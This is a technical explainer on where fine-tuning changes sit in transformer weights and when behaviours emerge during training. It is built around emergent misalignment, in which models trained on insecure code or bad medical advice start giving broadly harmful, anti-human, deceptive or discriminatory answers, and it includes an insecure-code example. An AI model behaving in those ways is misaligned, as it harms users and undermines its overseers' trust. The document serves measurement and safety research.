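# Where fine-tuned behaviours are stored in model weights and when they emerge during training

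## What fine-tuning changes in a model

Fine-tuning trains a working language model further, usually on a small, specialised set of examples, to change its behaviour. For example, developers fine-tune general models to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text, but not the program that runs the model. The cause of any new behaviour therefore lies in the difference between the old and new weights, which anyone who has both sets can calculate by subtraction. Finding the cause within that difference is still hard, because fine-tuning typically changes a great many weights slightly, and most of those changes may have nothing to do with the new behaviour.

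The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study, whether or not its developers had already trained it to follow instructions. Many papers use "base" only for a model without such training, which makes their tables easy to misread. The weight update, ΔW, is the fine-tuned weights minus the base model's weights, calculated separately for each weight matrix.

### The parts of a transformer

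Nearly all current language models are transformers. A typical example is Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that is often used in this research. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). According to its configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, it represents each token as a vector of 5,120 numbers and passes that vector through 48 layers. Each layer has two blocks, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

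Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Qwen2.5-14B it consists of 40 parallel heads, each using slices of four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how strongly the current token draws on each earlier one, and the value and output matrices determine what the head adds to the residual stream. The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the 5,120 numbers to 13,824, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a "down-projection" matrix that brings the result back to 5,120.

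A direction is a vector in activation space along which a concept or behaviour varies. The further the residual stream lies along this vector, the stronger the behaviour tends to be.

### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

At each gradient step, the training program runs the model on a few examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. It then calculates how a small change in each trainable weight would affect the loss, and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, an example is a prompt with a desired response, and the loss falls as the model gives each token of that response a higher probability. A run can be short. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained for 750 steps, passing once through 6,000 examples, eight at a time. A copy of the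 weights saved at a given step is called a checkpoint, and subtracting the base model's weights from it gives ΔW at that step.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers instead of being given correct ones, a grader scores them, and the gradient step makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) trained coding models this way, starting from a supervised checkpoint. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test with an input below a chosen length, and 0 otherwise. When the limit was low, the models wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory on large inputs, an unwanted habit that the reward did not penalise. The paper then took the difference in weights between a loosely rewarded model and a strictly rewarded one, and used it to move the strict model's weights further from the loose model's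 without more training. On 141 problems that both the strict model and the adjusted model solved, the adjusted model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast. Subtracting weights can therefore isolate something about a behaviour, at least when the two training runs differ in only one respect.

### LoRA and its formula

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. Much of the evidence on where behaviours sit comes from a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. LoRA freezes the base weights. Beside each chosen matrix W₀ it trains a small addition, so that an input x yields W₀x + ΔWx, where

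ΔW = (α/r)BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k. The rank r is the number of independent directions in which the update can act, and the constant α scales the update. The trained B and A make up the adapter.

A down-projection matrix in Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120 × 13,824 entries, about 70.8 million. A rank-1 adapter for it has one column of 5,120 numbers and one row of 13,824, for a total of 18,944 parameters, or about one for every 3,700 entries in the matrix. Adapters this small make it practical to keep hundreds of checkpoints. Hu and colleagues cut the size of a GPT-3 checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes by training rank-4 adapters on only the query and value matrices.

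Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the model at step 0 is exactly the base model. The gradient for A contains B as a factor, so only B changes at the first step. After training, ΔW can be added to W₀ to get an ordinary model that runs as fast as the base model, and subtracted to recover the base model.

Hu and colleagues based LoRA on the hypothesis that fine-tuning needs only low-rank changes to a model's weights. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two could suffice for their tasks, even where the full rank was as high as 12,288. This result only covers task scores, so it doesn't show that LoRA and full fine-tuning have the same side effects. In some experiments, the two methods produce different behaviour from the same data.

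### Why the factors are ambiguous

B and A are not unique. Take any invertible r-by-r matrix M. Since MM⁻¹ is the identity,

BA = B(MM⁻¹)A = (BM)(M⁻¹A).

For any invertible matrix M, replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A leaves ΔW = BA unchanged, so the model gives the same output on every input. At rank 2, for example, M can replace the two columns of B with their sum and difference, while M⁻¹ adjusts the rows of A to compensate. A researcher who interprets "column 1 of B" is therefore interpreting an accident of how training reached ΔW.

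Gradient-based importance scores also depend on how ΔW is split into B and A. Multiplying B by a number c and dividing A by c leaves the model unchanged, but it multiplies the gradient for A by c and divides the gradient for B by c. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proved that rescaling each of an adapter's r components separately in this way can produce any ranking of them by gradient size. Comparing adapters by their factors is also unreliable. *GPart* (2026) points out that two adapters with the same ΔW but different random seeds generally have different factors, so they look dissimilar under a measure defined on the factors.

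*W2T* (2026) avoids this problem by working with ΔW itself. It uses the singular value decomposition to rewrite ΔW as a sum of r terms, each pairing one input direction with one output direction at a specific strength. The result is the same whichever B and A produced ΔW.

At rank 1, most of this ambiguity disappears, because M is a single nonzero number, B is one column b, and A is one row a. Multiplying b by a number and dividing a by the same number still leaves their product unchanged, so the length and sign of b are arbitrary, but the line it points along is fixed. On a down-projection, the row a turns the 13,824 hidden values into one number, and the model adds b, multiplied by that number and by α, to the residual stream, so the adapter only ever adds varying amounts of one direction.

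Rank-1 adapters are convenient for following a behaviour through training. Researchers can scale the vector b to length one at each checkpoint and measure the angle between one checkpoint and the next. When they compare separate runs, they have to ignore the sign of b or fix it by a convention. Comparing raw columns in the same way at rank 32 has no such clear meaning.

### Emergent misalignment, the usual test case

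To study when and where a behaviour arises, researchers need a behaviour that fine-tuning produces fairly reliably and that is easy to distinguish from the training task. Most have used emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned only on a narrow harmful task gives harmful answers to a broad range of questions.

The original training set consists of 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that contains an undisclosed security hole. In one example from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the user asks for a function that fetches alerts from the company's own web addresses. The assistant's pattern for recognising those addresses has an unescaped dot, which matches any character, so it also accepts "attacker-mycompany.com", which an outsider could register.

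Researchers then ask the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Most answers are normal, but some are misogynistic or express a wish to destroy humanity. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence, a minimum that excludes gibberish. According to Drake and Eberstadt's summary of the original work, the rate of misaligned answers was roughly 20% for GPT-4o, around 50% for the later GPT-4.1, and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

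*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts two controls that narrow down the cause. The effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but the data presented it as educational. So training on code is not enough to cause the effect, even if the code is insecure, and what the exchange implies about the assistant seems to matter.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) lists five standard training sets. One is insecure code. Another, "evil numbers", consists of random number sequences continued by a model that was told to be malicious, with results like 666. The other three are free-text advice: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. In one medical example, a user asks whether a new exercise routine and supplements affect eligibility to donate blood, and the assistant wrongly says they rule it out for at least six months.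 The medical set comes with matched good advice, which makes it useful for controlled experiments. The bad advice also has a strong effect. In Qwen2.5-32B with LoRA, Drake and Eberstadt measured 25% to 28% misaligned answers after training on bad medical advice and under 0.4% after good advice, compared with about 3% for insecure code in the instruction-tuned model.

Emergent misalignment produces harmful answers to harmless questions, unlike a jailbreak, in which a model complies with a harmful request. Rao and colleagues ran a standard jailbreaking benchmark on their models and found no strong sign of jailbreaking.

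A model fine-tuned to write faulty address patterns can become misaligned in unrelated ways, such as in what it says about humanity. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this result. Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn the narrow task alone, but only with a KL divergence penalty added to the loss. The general solution reaches a lower loss and is more robust to perturbation, so ordinary training tends to produce it.

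Li and colleagues object to calling the harmful behaviour "unexpected". They ran the base model on 822 test prompts and measured how far each prompt's activations lay from the average of the training data. The closer a prompt lay, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and data. Rewriting the same content in another format, advice as code or code as advice, cut the effect by 52.5% on average. The correlation somewhat overstates the relationship, because they averaged prompts in small groups and showed the best layer for each model. It also predicts only which prompts will draw harmful answers once the effect exists, not whether the effect will appear. Still, it is evidence against the idea that the model becomes harmful on all prompts at once. The harmful answers are concentrated on prompts whose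 activations are close to the training data's, and surface features of the data, such as its format, affect which prompts those are.

Surface features such as answer length can also mislead researchers. In experiments by Rao and colleagues, misaligned models seemed to recover after about 40 good examples and then to resist further misalignment. However, the good answers in the data were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign a recovered model again.

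### Four meanings of "stored"

"The behaviour is stored in layer 30" can mean at least four things, and each calls for its own measurement.

1. The weights in layer 30 changed most. One measures the size of ΔW there, usually as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
2. The changes in layer 30 suffice. Copy them into the base model, leave everything else alone, and the behaviour appears.
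3. The changes in layer 30 are necessary. Reset those weights to their base values in the fine-tuned model, and the behaviour goes away.
4. The behaviour is readable at layer 30. A simple classifier that takes the activations there as input can tell whether the behaviour is present.

ΔW as a whole is trivially sufficient and necessary for the fine-tuned behaviour, since adding it to the base model gives the fine-tuned model and removing it gives the base model back. A part of ΔW can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. If two layers have each learned the behaviour independently, the change to either layer is sufficient, but the model can do without one of them. If layer 10 has to produce a signal that layer 30 turns into words, the behaviour requires the changes to both layers. The size of a change doesn't show whether it is sufficient or necessary,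 because a large change may affect only inputs that rarely occur.

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, came close to making all four measurements on one family of models, OLMo2, and the results disagree. In the 13-billion-parameter model, weights changed most in the last layers, by over 0.10 compared with about 0.05 in the early layers. Adapters, however, worked best in the middle layers. The 7-billion model solved 37.5% of a set of school mathematics problems when LoRA adapters were confined to the upper-middle fifth of its layers, against 28% with adapters in every layer. In the 1-billion model, adapters in the top fifth alone did worse than adapters in every layer. In the 32-billion model, the next token could be decoded directly only from late layers, with accuracy under 5% for the first 50 layers and then rising past 60% on one benchmark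 within the last 14. To test whether particular layers were necessary, the researchers swapped blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned 13-billion models, which changed scores on a knowledge test by 0.001 to 0.003.

The swap effects are too small to show that any part of the model is necessary. The adapter result does not quite show sufficiency either. It shows where training can put a skill when confined to one place, but an ordinary run may put it elsewhere. Still, choosing layers by the size of the change would have meant picking the last ones, where adapters did poorly. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) reports the same mismatch across many models. The changes get larger toward the upper layers, but change in the middle layers correlates best with improvement.

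But the size of a weight change is sometimes a useful guide to its importance. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes models trained to judge their own knowledge. Applying only the largest 5% to 10% of the individual weight changes to the original model preserved most of the gain. This can be consistent with the layer studies, which rank whole layers rather than individual weights. Locating a fact in a model may not show where to edit it, however. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested causal tracing, which locates a fact by restoring activations in a corrupted run. Tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success after accounting for the choice of layer.

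The same four meanings apply to directions as well as layers, and in emergent misalignment a direction can also fit some of them and not others. Drake and Eberstadt tested an "evil persona" vector that they had built without any emergent-misalignment data. Adding it to the residual stream was enough to make all three models they tried give misaligned answers, 11.5% of the time in the ordinary instruction-tuned one. Removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice did not reduce the misalignment, whereas removing that model's own misalignment direction cut the rate from about 21% to 10%. The weights had not changed much along the evil persona vector either, since the updates lined up with it at only 1.04 to 1.49 times the chance level. A second direction, taken from misaligned answers, could separate misaligned from aligned text in the activations of a model that had not been fine-tuned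 at all and almost never gave misaligned answers.

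## Setting up a training run whose checkpoints can be compared

To conclude that a behaviour appeared between step 100 and step 120, a researcher needs a measurement that differs between those checkpoints by more than chance would explain. To attribute the behaviour to the training data, they also need evidence that fine-tuning in general would not have produced it. Both depend on choices made before the run starts.

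### The behaviour and its control

The behaviour has to occur often enough to measure, which makes insecure code a poor choice for many open models. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code and got misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. The same kind of code presented as teaching material, which is meant to be the harmless control, gave 4.5% to 8.0%. Because the control gave the higher rates, these runs can't show when insecure code starts to cause misalignment. For other experiments, Nadaf used published models trained on bad advice. Before using computing time on new runs, Nadaf required one of these models to reach 15% on the full evaluation, and it reached 24%.

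When a model has been trained to give reckless financial advice, giving that advice is not evidence of broad misalignment, so Nadaf excludes answers on the training topic. In one set of runs, this removed about a third of the answers that had been counted as misaligned.

A matched control has the same settings and prompts, but good answers in place of bad ones. If the two runs differ at the same step, the content of the answers is the likely cause. Adding the control doubles the amount of training. The answers should also match in length, since a mismatch can look like a change in alignment. Some popular controls are less closely matched than they appear. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the secure-code set shares under 5% of its prompts with the insecure set, although Drake and Eberstadt describe it as the same requests completed safely.

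Harmless but odd data can also produce some misalignment. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 examples of unpopular taste in art, music and architecture. Afterwards, 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Training on 200 factual answers about topics such as manure and stool samples gave 4.52%. So a 5% rate after training on harmful data is weak evidence that the harmful content caused the misalignment, unless a comparably strange but harmless dataset produces a lower rate.

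### Seeds, adapters and learning rate

The seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting values of LoRA's A matrix and the order of the examples. Drake and Eberstadt trained one LoRA setup on insecure code with five seeds. Four of the resulting instruction-tuned models were misaligned more often than their controls, and the fifth was misaligned 0.12% of the time, the same as its control. One run is enough to show that a behaviour can arise and to follow it closely, but showing when it usually arises takes several. Using five seeds, each with a control, requires ten runs.

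Pooling four of those seeds gave 3,200 answers per condition. The difference between insecure and secure code was 3.31 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 6.28. If all the answers had been independent, the interval would have run from about 2.7 to 3.9. Similarity between answers to the same question or from the same run could explain the extra width.

The main trade-off in choosing an adapter is between ease of interpretation and freedom in where the weights can change. A rank-1 adapter on one matrix is the easiest to interpret, but the researcher must decide in advance where the change can go. Rank-32 adapters on every attention and MLP matrix, a common setup for producing emergent misalignment, are harder to interpret but allow changes in any of those matrices.

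Adapter placement may even determine whether training has any effect. Domingues and colleagues found almost no change in Qwen3.8-27B after training on any of thirteen harmful datasets. They suggest a possible explanation is that the adapters did not modify the mechanism that replaces ordinary attention in 48 of the model's 64 layers. The result may therefore be due more to the adapter than to the model.

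The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. Many of these experiments use 10⁻⁵. When Drake and Eberstadt lowered it to 3 × 10⁻⁶, a rank-1 adapter learned nothing, not even to write code. The narrow task is therefore worth scoring at every checkpoint too, since a flat misalignment curve could just mean that the model hasn't learned its training data. A high learning rate squeezes the change into a few steps and can damage coherence.

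### How often to save

The same step number can correspond to different amounts of training data in different runs. Drake and Eberstadt and Nadaf both trained on 6,000 code examples, but in batches of 8 and 16, so step 200 comes after 1,600 examples in one run and 3,200 in the other. Domingues and colleagues set the batch size in tokens, so the number of examples per step varies with the dataset. Each checkpoint should be saved with the number of examples and tokens the model has been trained on so far.

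Equal gaps in steps are also not equal gaps in learning. The learning rate often falls in a straight line to zero. After a fraction t of the run, the share of the total learning rate already used is then

1 − (1 − t)²,

which is 44% a quarter of the way through and 75% at the halfway point. Nadaf's standard recipe saves at steps 94, 188, 282 and 375, so nearly half of the total has gone before the first checkpoint. In a separate measurement, Nadaf found that the first optimiser step predicted which prompts would shift most, and that this relationship was already in place by step 20. It makes sense to save densely at the start, say every 5 steps up to step 100 and every 25 after that, for about 31 checkpoints in a run of this length.

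Storage is rarely a problem with adapters. A rank-32 adapter on all the attention and MLP matrices of Qwen2.5-14B has about 138 million parameters and takes up 275 megabytes at 16-bit precision, compared with roughly 30 gigabytes for the full model. Resuming training exactly from a checkpoint also requires the optimiser's state, which adds two numbers per trained weight for the usual Adam optimiser. Scoring takes more work, since 31 checkpoints at 400 answers each require generating and judging 12,400 answers.

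### Judged answers

The usual score is the judged rate described earlier, with cut-offs of 30 for alignment and 50 for coherence. Its main advantage is that it measures what the model writes, but the percentage depends heavily on the cut-offs, the judge and the denominator.

Judges tend to give round numbers. Across 2,100 answers, Nadaf's judge used only ten different alignment scores, and 20 and 30 together made up more than four-fifths of them. With the threshold at 30, the misalignment rate mostly reflects how often the judge gave 20 rather than 30. Gupta and colleagues re-scored the answers of a model trained on a legal dataset and got a misalignment rate of 26.87% when a score of exactly 30 counted as acceptable, and 42.00% when it counted as misaligned. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, gave 32.71% either way. Replacing GPT-4o mini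 with GPT-5 mini as the judge raised the rate from 3.72% to 8.02% on identical answers from the model trained on unpopular tastes.

The misalignment rate also depends on which answers are included in the denominator. Drake and Eberstadt's replication of the original experiment found a rate of 6.6% among coherent answers, 4.8% among all answers, and 4.0% with a scorer that ignores answers written as code. Nadaf produced a more extreme case by adding a misalignment direction to an untouched model's activations at increasing strengths. At one strength, 98% of answers were coherent and the misalignment rate among all answers was 45%. At the next, only about 5% were coherent and the rate fell to about 5%. This drop did not mean the model was recovering, since 87% of the coherent answers were misaligned.

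The direction of a change depends less on scoring choices than its size does. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) varied the threshold between 20 and 40 for 75 runs, and the direction of the change was consistent in over 96% of them at every setting. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), two judges used their scales quite differently but agreed moderately on which answers were better (rank correlation 0.60). The practical rule is to fix the judge, threshold and denominator before the run, and to compare rates only with others scored the same way.

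### How small a change is visible

Suppose a checkpoint's true rate is 6%, and a researcher samples 50 answers to each of 8 questions. If the 400 answers are independent, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.06 × 0.94/400) ≈ 0.012,

or 1.2 percentage points. The difference between two such checkpoints has a standard error √2 times as large, about 1.7 points. An observed difference therefore has to exceed about 3.3 points (1.96 standard errors) before a 95% interval excludes zero.

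A true rise of 3.3 points would pass that test only about half the time. To be detected four times in five, a rise must be about 2.8 standard errors. Because the standard error grows with the rate, a rate of 6% would have to rise to nearly 12%. Detecting a rise from 6% to 7% as reliably would take about 9,500 answers per checkpoint. Even zero misaligned answers in 400 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%.

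Saving more checkpoints doesn't help with this, and comparing more of them produces more false positives. If a researcher compares 40 checkpoints with the base model and nothing has changed, an average of one will exceed the upper limit of the 95% interval by chance.

Answers to the same question are often alike, so 400 answers can contain less information than 400 independent ones. With m answers per question and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). When m = 50, a correlation of just 0.1 raises the standard error from 1.2 points to 2.9. In the worst case, one question draws misaligned answers 48% of the time and the other seven never do. The average is still 6%, but the standard error across the eight question averages is also 6 points. Something similar happened in Nadaf's runs on code, where three of the eight standard questions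 never drew a misaligned answer from any model and one question dominated the results for every model.

The larger error applies to a claim that the model has become broadly misaligned, because the eight questions are then a sample from all the questions one might have asked. Miller (2024) treats questions this way in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If the claim is only that the rate on these eight questions rose between two checkpoints, the questions are the same both times, so 1.2 points per checkpoint is about right, or slightly too large. Miller recommends subtracting scores question by question before calculating the error, so that differences in difficulty cancel.

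For broad claims it is much better to add questions than answers. With n questions and K answers to each, Miller gives the variance of the average score as

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n,

where x is a question's true rate and σ² is the random variation between answers to it. Raising K shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, with true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, four answers per question halve the variance compared with one, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Eight answers to each of 50 questions therefore usually beat 50 answers to each of 8, for the same number of answers.

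Miller advises against reducing the noise by sampling at a lower temperature, because this changes the behaviour under study. A lower temperature makes the model favour its most probable words, so an answer that appears 6% of the time might disappear.

*evalci* (2026) is a Python library that does these paired and clustered calculations. They are worth doing because the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small, according to a finding cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). As a simple check, that paper also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference is noise.

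### The preference margin

The alternative to judging new answers is to write down a bad and a good answer to each prompt once, and measure how probable each checkpoint makes them. For a prompt x and an answer y of |y| tokens, the length-normalised log-likelihood under model M is

q_M(y | x) = (1/|y|) Σₜ log P_M(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎).

The preference margin is the value for the bad answer minus the value for the good one:

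S_M = q_M(y_bad | x) − q_M(y_good | x).

Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers the total log-likelihood. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) uses this margin to study attention heads, and also subtracts the base model's margin to get the change due to fine-tuning. In the model trained on bad medical advice, the average change was about 0.45 on the main set of prompts. Since e^0.45 ≈ 1.57, a typical token of the bad answer became 1.57 times as probable relative to a typical token of the good one.

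Measuring the margin involves no sampling of answers, so the σ² term in Miller's formula disappears and only the choice of prompts adds error. The margin can also move long before a misaligned answer appears in 400 samples. An onset date from the margin may therefore be earlier than one from judged answers in the same run, so the two dates are not interchangeable.

The weakness is that the model may never write anything like the fixed answers. Haseeb and Tahir caution that their margin does not directly estimate the rate of misaligned answers. Both answers in each of their pairs also came from the model trained on medical advice, which could bias comparisons with other models. A margin can also rise only because the good answer became less probable, so it helps to report the probabilities of the two answers separately. A control is as necessary here as with judged answers. In Nadaf's experiments,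 the average margin rose after training on the educational code as well as on the insecure code.

Nadaf built the pairs by sampling 96 candidates per prompt from three misaligned models and taking both answers from that pool, so that a pair would not simply contrast fine-tuned with ordinary text. The two answers also had to be similar in length, because Nadaf's version of the margin sums log-probabilities without dividing by length. Nadaf first limited the difference to 16 tokens and then to 32, but these limits excluded the most misaligned answers, which tended to be long, so Nadaf settled on 96 tokens. This produced 195 usable pairs over 75 prompts. A researcher can use a set like this to score every checkpoint with little compute and reserve judged samples for the steps around which the margin moves.

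### A benchmark with eight behaviours

Both methods usually reduce misalignment to one number. In November 2026 Domingues and colleagues released EMERGE, a benchmark that scores eight behaviours separately: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. It has 3,202 test items, about 400 per behaviour, and excludes items on the same subject as the training data. Two judge models from different companies score every answer.

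For each behaviour, the reported shift is the rise in its rate as a share of the possible rise:

Δ = (rate after − rate before)/(1 − rate before).

Zero means no change and 1 means the behaviour now appears in every scored answer. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on thirteen harmful datasets, using rank-32 LoRA. Averaged over the datasets, the results were:

| Model | Mean shift, all behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in capability (points) |
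|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

The controls showed almost no shift on average (−0.023, against 0.233 for the harmful datasets). The one clear exception was Ministral trained on secure code, which shifted by 0.275. Secure code is the only control without matched prompts. Part of Ministral's high score may also reflect lost ability, since it lost the most capability of the eight.

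The deception column is easy to misread because Gemma-4-31B already gave deceptive answers to 70% of the items before fine-tuning. An average rise of about 12 points therefore appears as a shift of 0.425.

Across the 104 fine-tuned models, the original eight questions captured the overall amount of misalignment well, with a rank correlation of 0.84 to the mean shift. They were worse at showing the kind of misalignment. Two models with identical rates on those questions typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the eight questions, yet discrimination rose by 0.18. A researcher who tracked that run with the eight questions alone could have concluded that misalignment never emerged.

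The models' ranking barely changed across fifteen combinations of thresholds. But each model was trained on each dataset with only one seed, so the benchmark's error bars cover the choice of test items but not variation between training runs. A full pass takes about 32,000 answers at ten per item, which is too many for every checkpoint of a long run but feasible for the first, the last and a few in between.

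## Finding when a behaviour appears

The onset of a behaviour is the first checkpoint at which a stated measure passes a stated threshold, so one run can have several valid onsets. For example, if the rate of misaligned answers climbs from zero to 40%, it passes 1% earlier than 20%. Two papers may therefore report different onset steps even if the behaviour developed in the same way.

Researchers have looked for the onset of a behaviour in the model's answers, the training loss, the size of the gradients, and the path of the adapter's weights. Only the answers show the behaviour itself. The other signals take almost no compute to record at every step, so they would be useful if they reliably changed at the same time as the behaviour or shortly before it.

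### Onset in the model's answers

Dating a behaviour by its first threshold crossing tends to place it too early, because comparing many checkpoints produces false positives. If nothing has changed, the chance that at least one of 40 checkpoints exceeds the upper limit of a 95% interval is 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or about 64%. Requiring two consecutive checkpoints above the limit reduces this to about 2%, if their errors are independent. Even then, the behaviour could have appeared at any step between the last checkpoint below the threshold and the first one above it.

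*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* trained twelve open models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, with about eight checkpoints over 40 steps. It dated the onset of misalignment by the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code model was not significantly less aligned than its control. Seven combinations of model and seed became misaligned, and for these the last such checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a date from a single run could be wrong by a factor of two.

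By the last safe checkpoint, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task of writing insecure code, so the paper describes misalignment as a late effect of overtraining. But it sometimes appeared early in the run. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, was safe only until step 8 with either seed, a fifth of the way through. "Safe" here means "not significantly less aligned". Each checkpoint was scored on 720 completions, and a larger sample might have shown a small difference at some of the safe ones.

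By contrast, all twelve models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, after learning an average of only 38.6% of the task, and none could reach 90% of the task while staying aligned. The paper attributes this to overlap between bad medical advice and the test questions about safety and harm, which have little to do with insecure code. If so, part of the early misalignment may be the models applying the narrow task to the test questions.

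### Training loss and gradient norms

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, examined how closely broad alignment follows the training loss. They used LoRA to fine-tune two Qwen2.5-32B models and Phi-4 on data such as risky financial advice and insecure code. In most cases, misalignment increased roughly in line with the fall in the logarithm of the loss. A fall in loss from 0.4 to 0.2 would then go with the same increase in misalignment as a fall from 1.6 to 0.8, which is four times as large. Misalignment can therefore keep growing while the loss curve looks almost flat.

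A task score can level off near its maximum while the loss continues to fall, which may partly explain how models trained on insecure code could learn most of the task before they became misaligned. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the correlation between task progress and alignment benchmark scores averaged 0.07.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues also looked for ways to get a low training loss without the misalignment. They tried 29 learning-rate schedules, all with one model and the financial data. With 24 test questions, some runs seemed 16 or 17 points better aligned than others despite a lower loss. The largest such difference was only about 4 points when they used 200 or more questions, so most of the apparent advantage was noise.

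In these runs, loss predicted alignment better on 320 questions designed to test harmfulness (correlation 0.84) than on 200 ordinary user questions (0.51). On the ordinary questions, loss accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in alignment between runs.

A smooth logarithmic loss curve can't show by itself when misalignment begins, but it is more useful for comparing runs. A run with a higher learning rate may become misaligned earlier simply because it learns everything earlier. Plotting misalignment against loss as well as step number helps to distinguish this from misalignment that appears earlier relative to the rest of what the model learns.

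The gradient norm is the length of the vector of the loss's slopes for every trainable weight. It is large when small changes to the weights would change the loss a lot. According to Truong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, Arnold and Lörch (2025) found in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in Emergent Misalignment* that behaviour changed well after the gradient norm peaked, so the peak could serve as an early warning.

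But gradient norms rise for other reasons too. When Rao and colleagues trained a model on harmful, then safe, then harmful financial advice, the norm spiked each time they switched datasets. They saw only one other spike, an isolated one near step 200, and considered it spurious. The norm was lower throughout the safe phase. They suggest that the model may resist misalignment and so need larger updates to learn harmful answers. Answer length could be another reason, since their safe answers were originally much longer, and averaging over more tokens tends to reduce the noise in a gradient. With LoRA, the norm also depends on how training has split ΔW into B and A.

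### Turns in the path of the weights

With a rank-1 adapter, researchers can follow the vector b through training like a moving point. Let v(t) be this vector at step t. The local rotation measure compares where the vector came from with where it goes next:

R(t) = cos(v(t−5) − v(t), v(t+5) − v(t)).

Both differences start at the current position. On a straight path, one difference points backward and the other forward, so R = −1. R is 0 at a right-angle turn and +1 if the vector goes back the way it came, because the two differences then point the same way.

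In two dimensions, for example, if the vector was at (0, 0) five steps ago and is now at (1, 0), the backward difference is (−1, 0).

| Position five steps later | Forward difference | R | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | −1 | straight |
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | −0.71 | 45° turn |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | right-angle turn |
| (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | +1 | reversal |

A turn through an angle θ gives R = −cos θ. If b grows longer without changing direction, its path is straight and R stays at −1.

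The two-dimensional case is misleading about noise, however. Two independent random steps in a plane can easily point in similar or opposite directions, so R could be almost anything. In n dimensions, the cosine between two independent random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.014 for the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen2.5-14B's residual stream. Pure noise therefore nearly always gives R ≈ 0, the same value as a right-angle turn.

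Real training combines steady movement with noise. Suppose each step moves the vector by the same amount g in a fixed direction and adds independent noise with a typical length of σ. With k steps on each side of t, the steady parts add up to kg, while the noise only grows to about σ√k. In high dimensions the noise terms are nearly at right angles to everything else, so

R ≈ −k²g²/(k²g² + kσ²) = −kg²/(kg² + σ²).

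If σ² = 5g², a window of five steps gives R = −0.5 even though the underlying path is straight. When the steady movement weakens for a while, R rises toward zero and the plot shows a peak, although the path has not turned.

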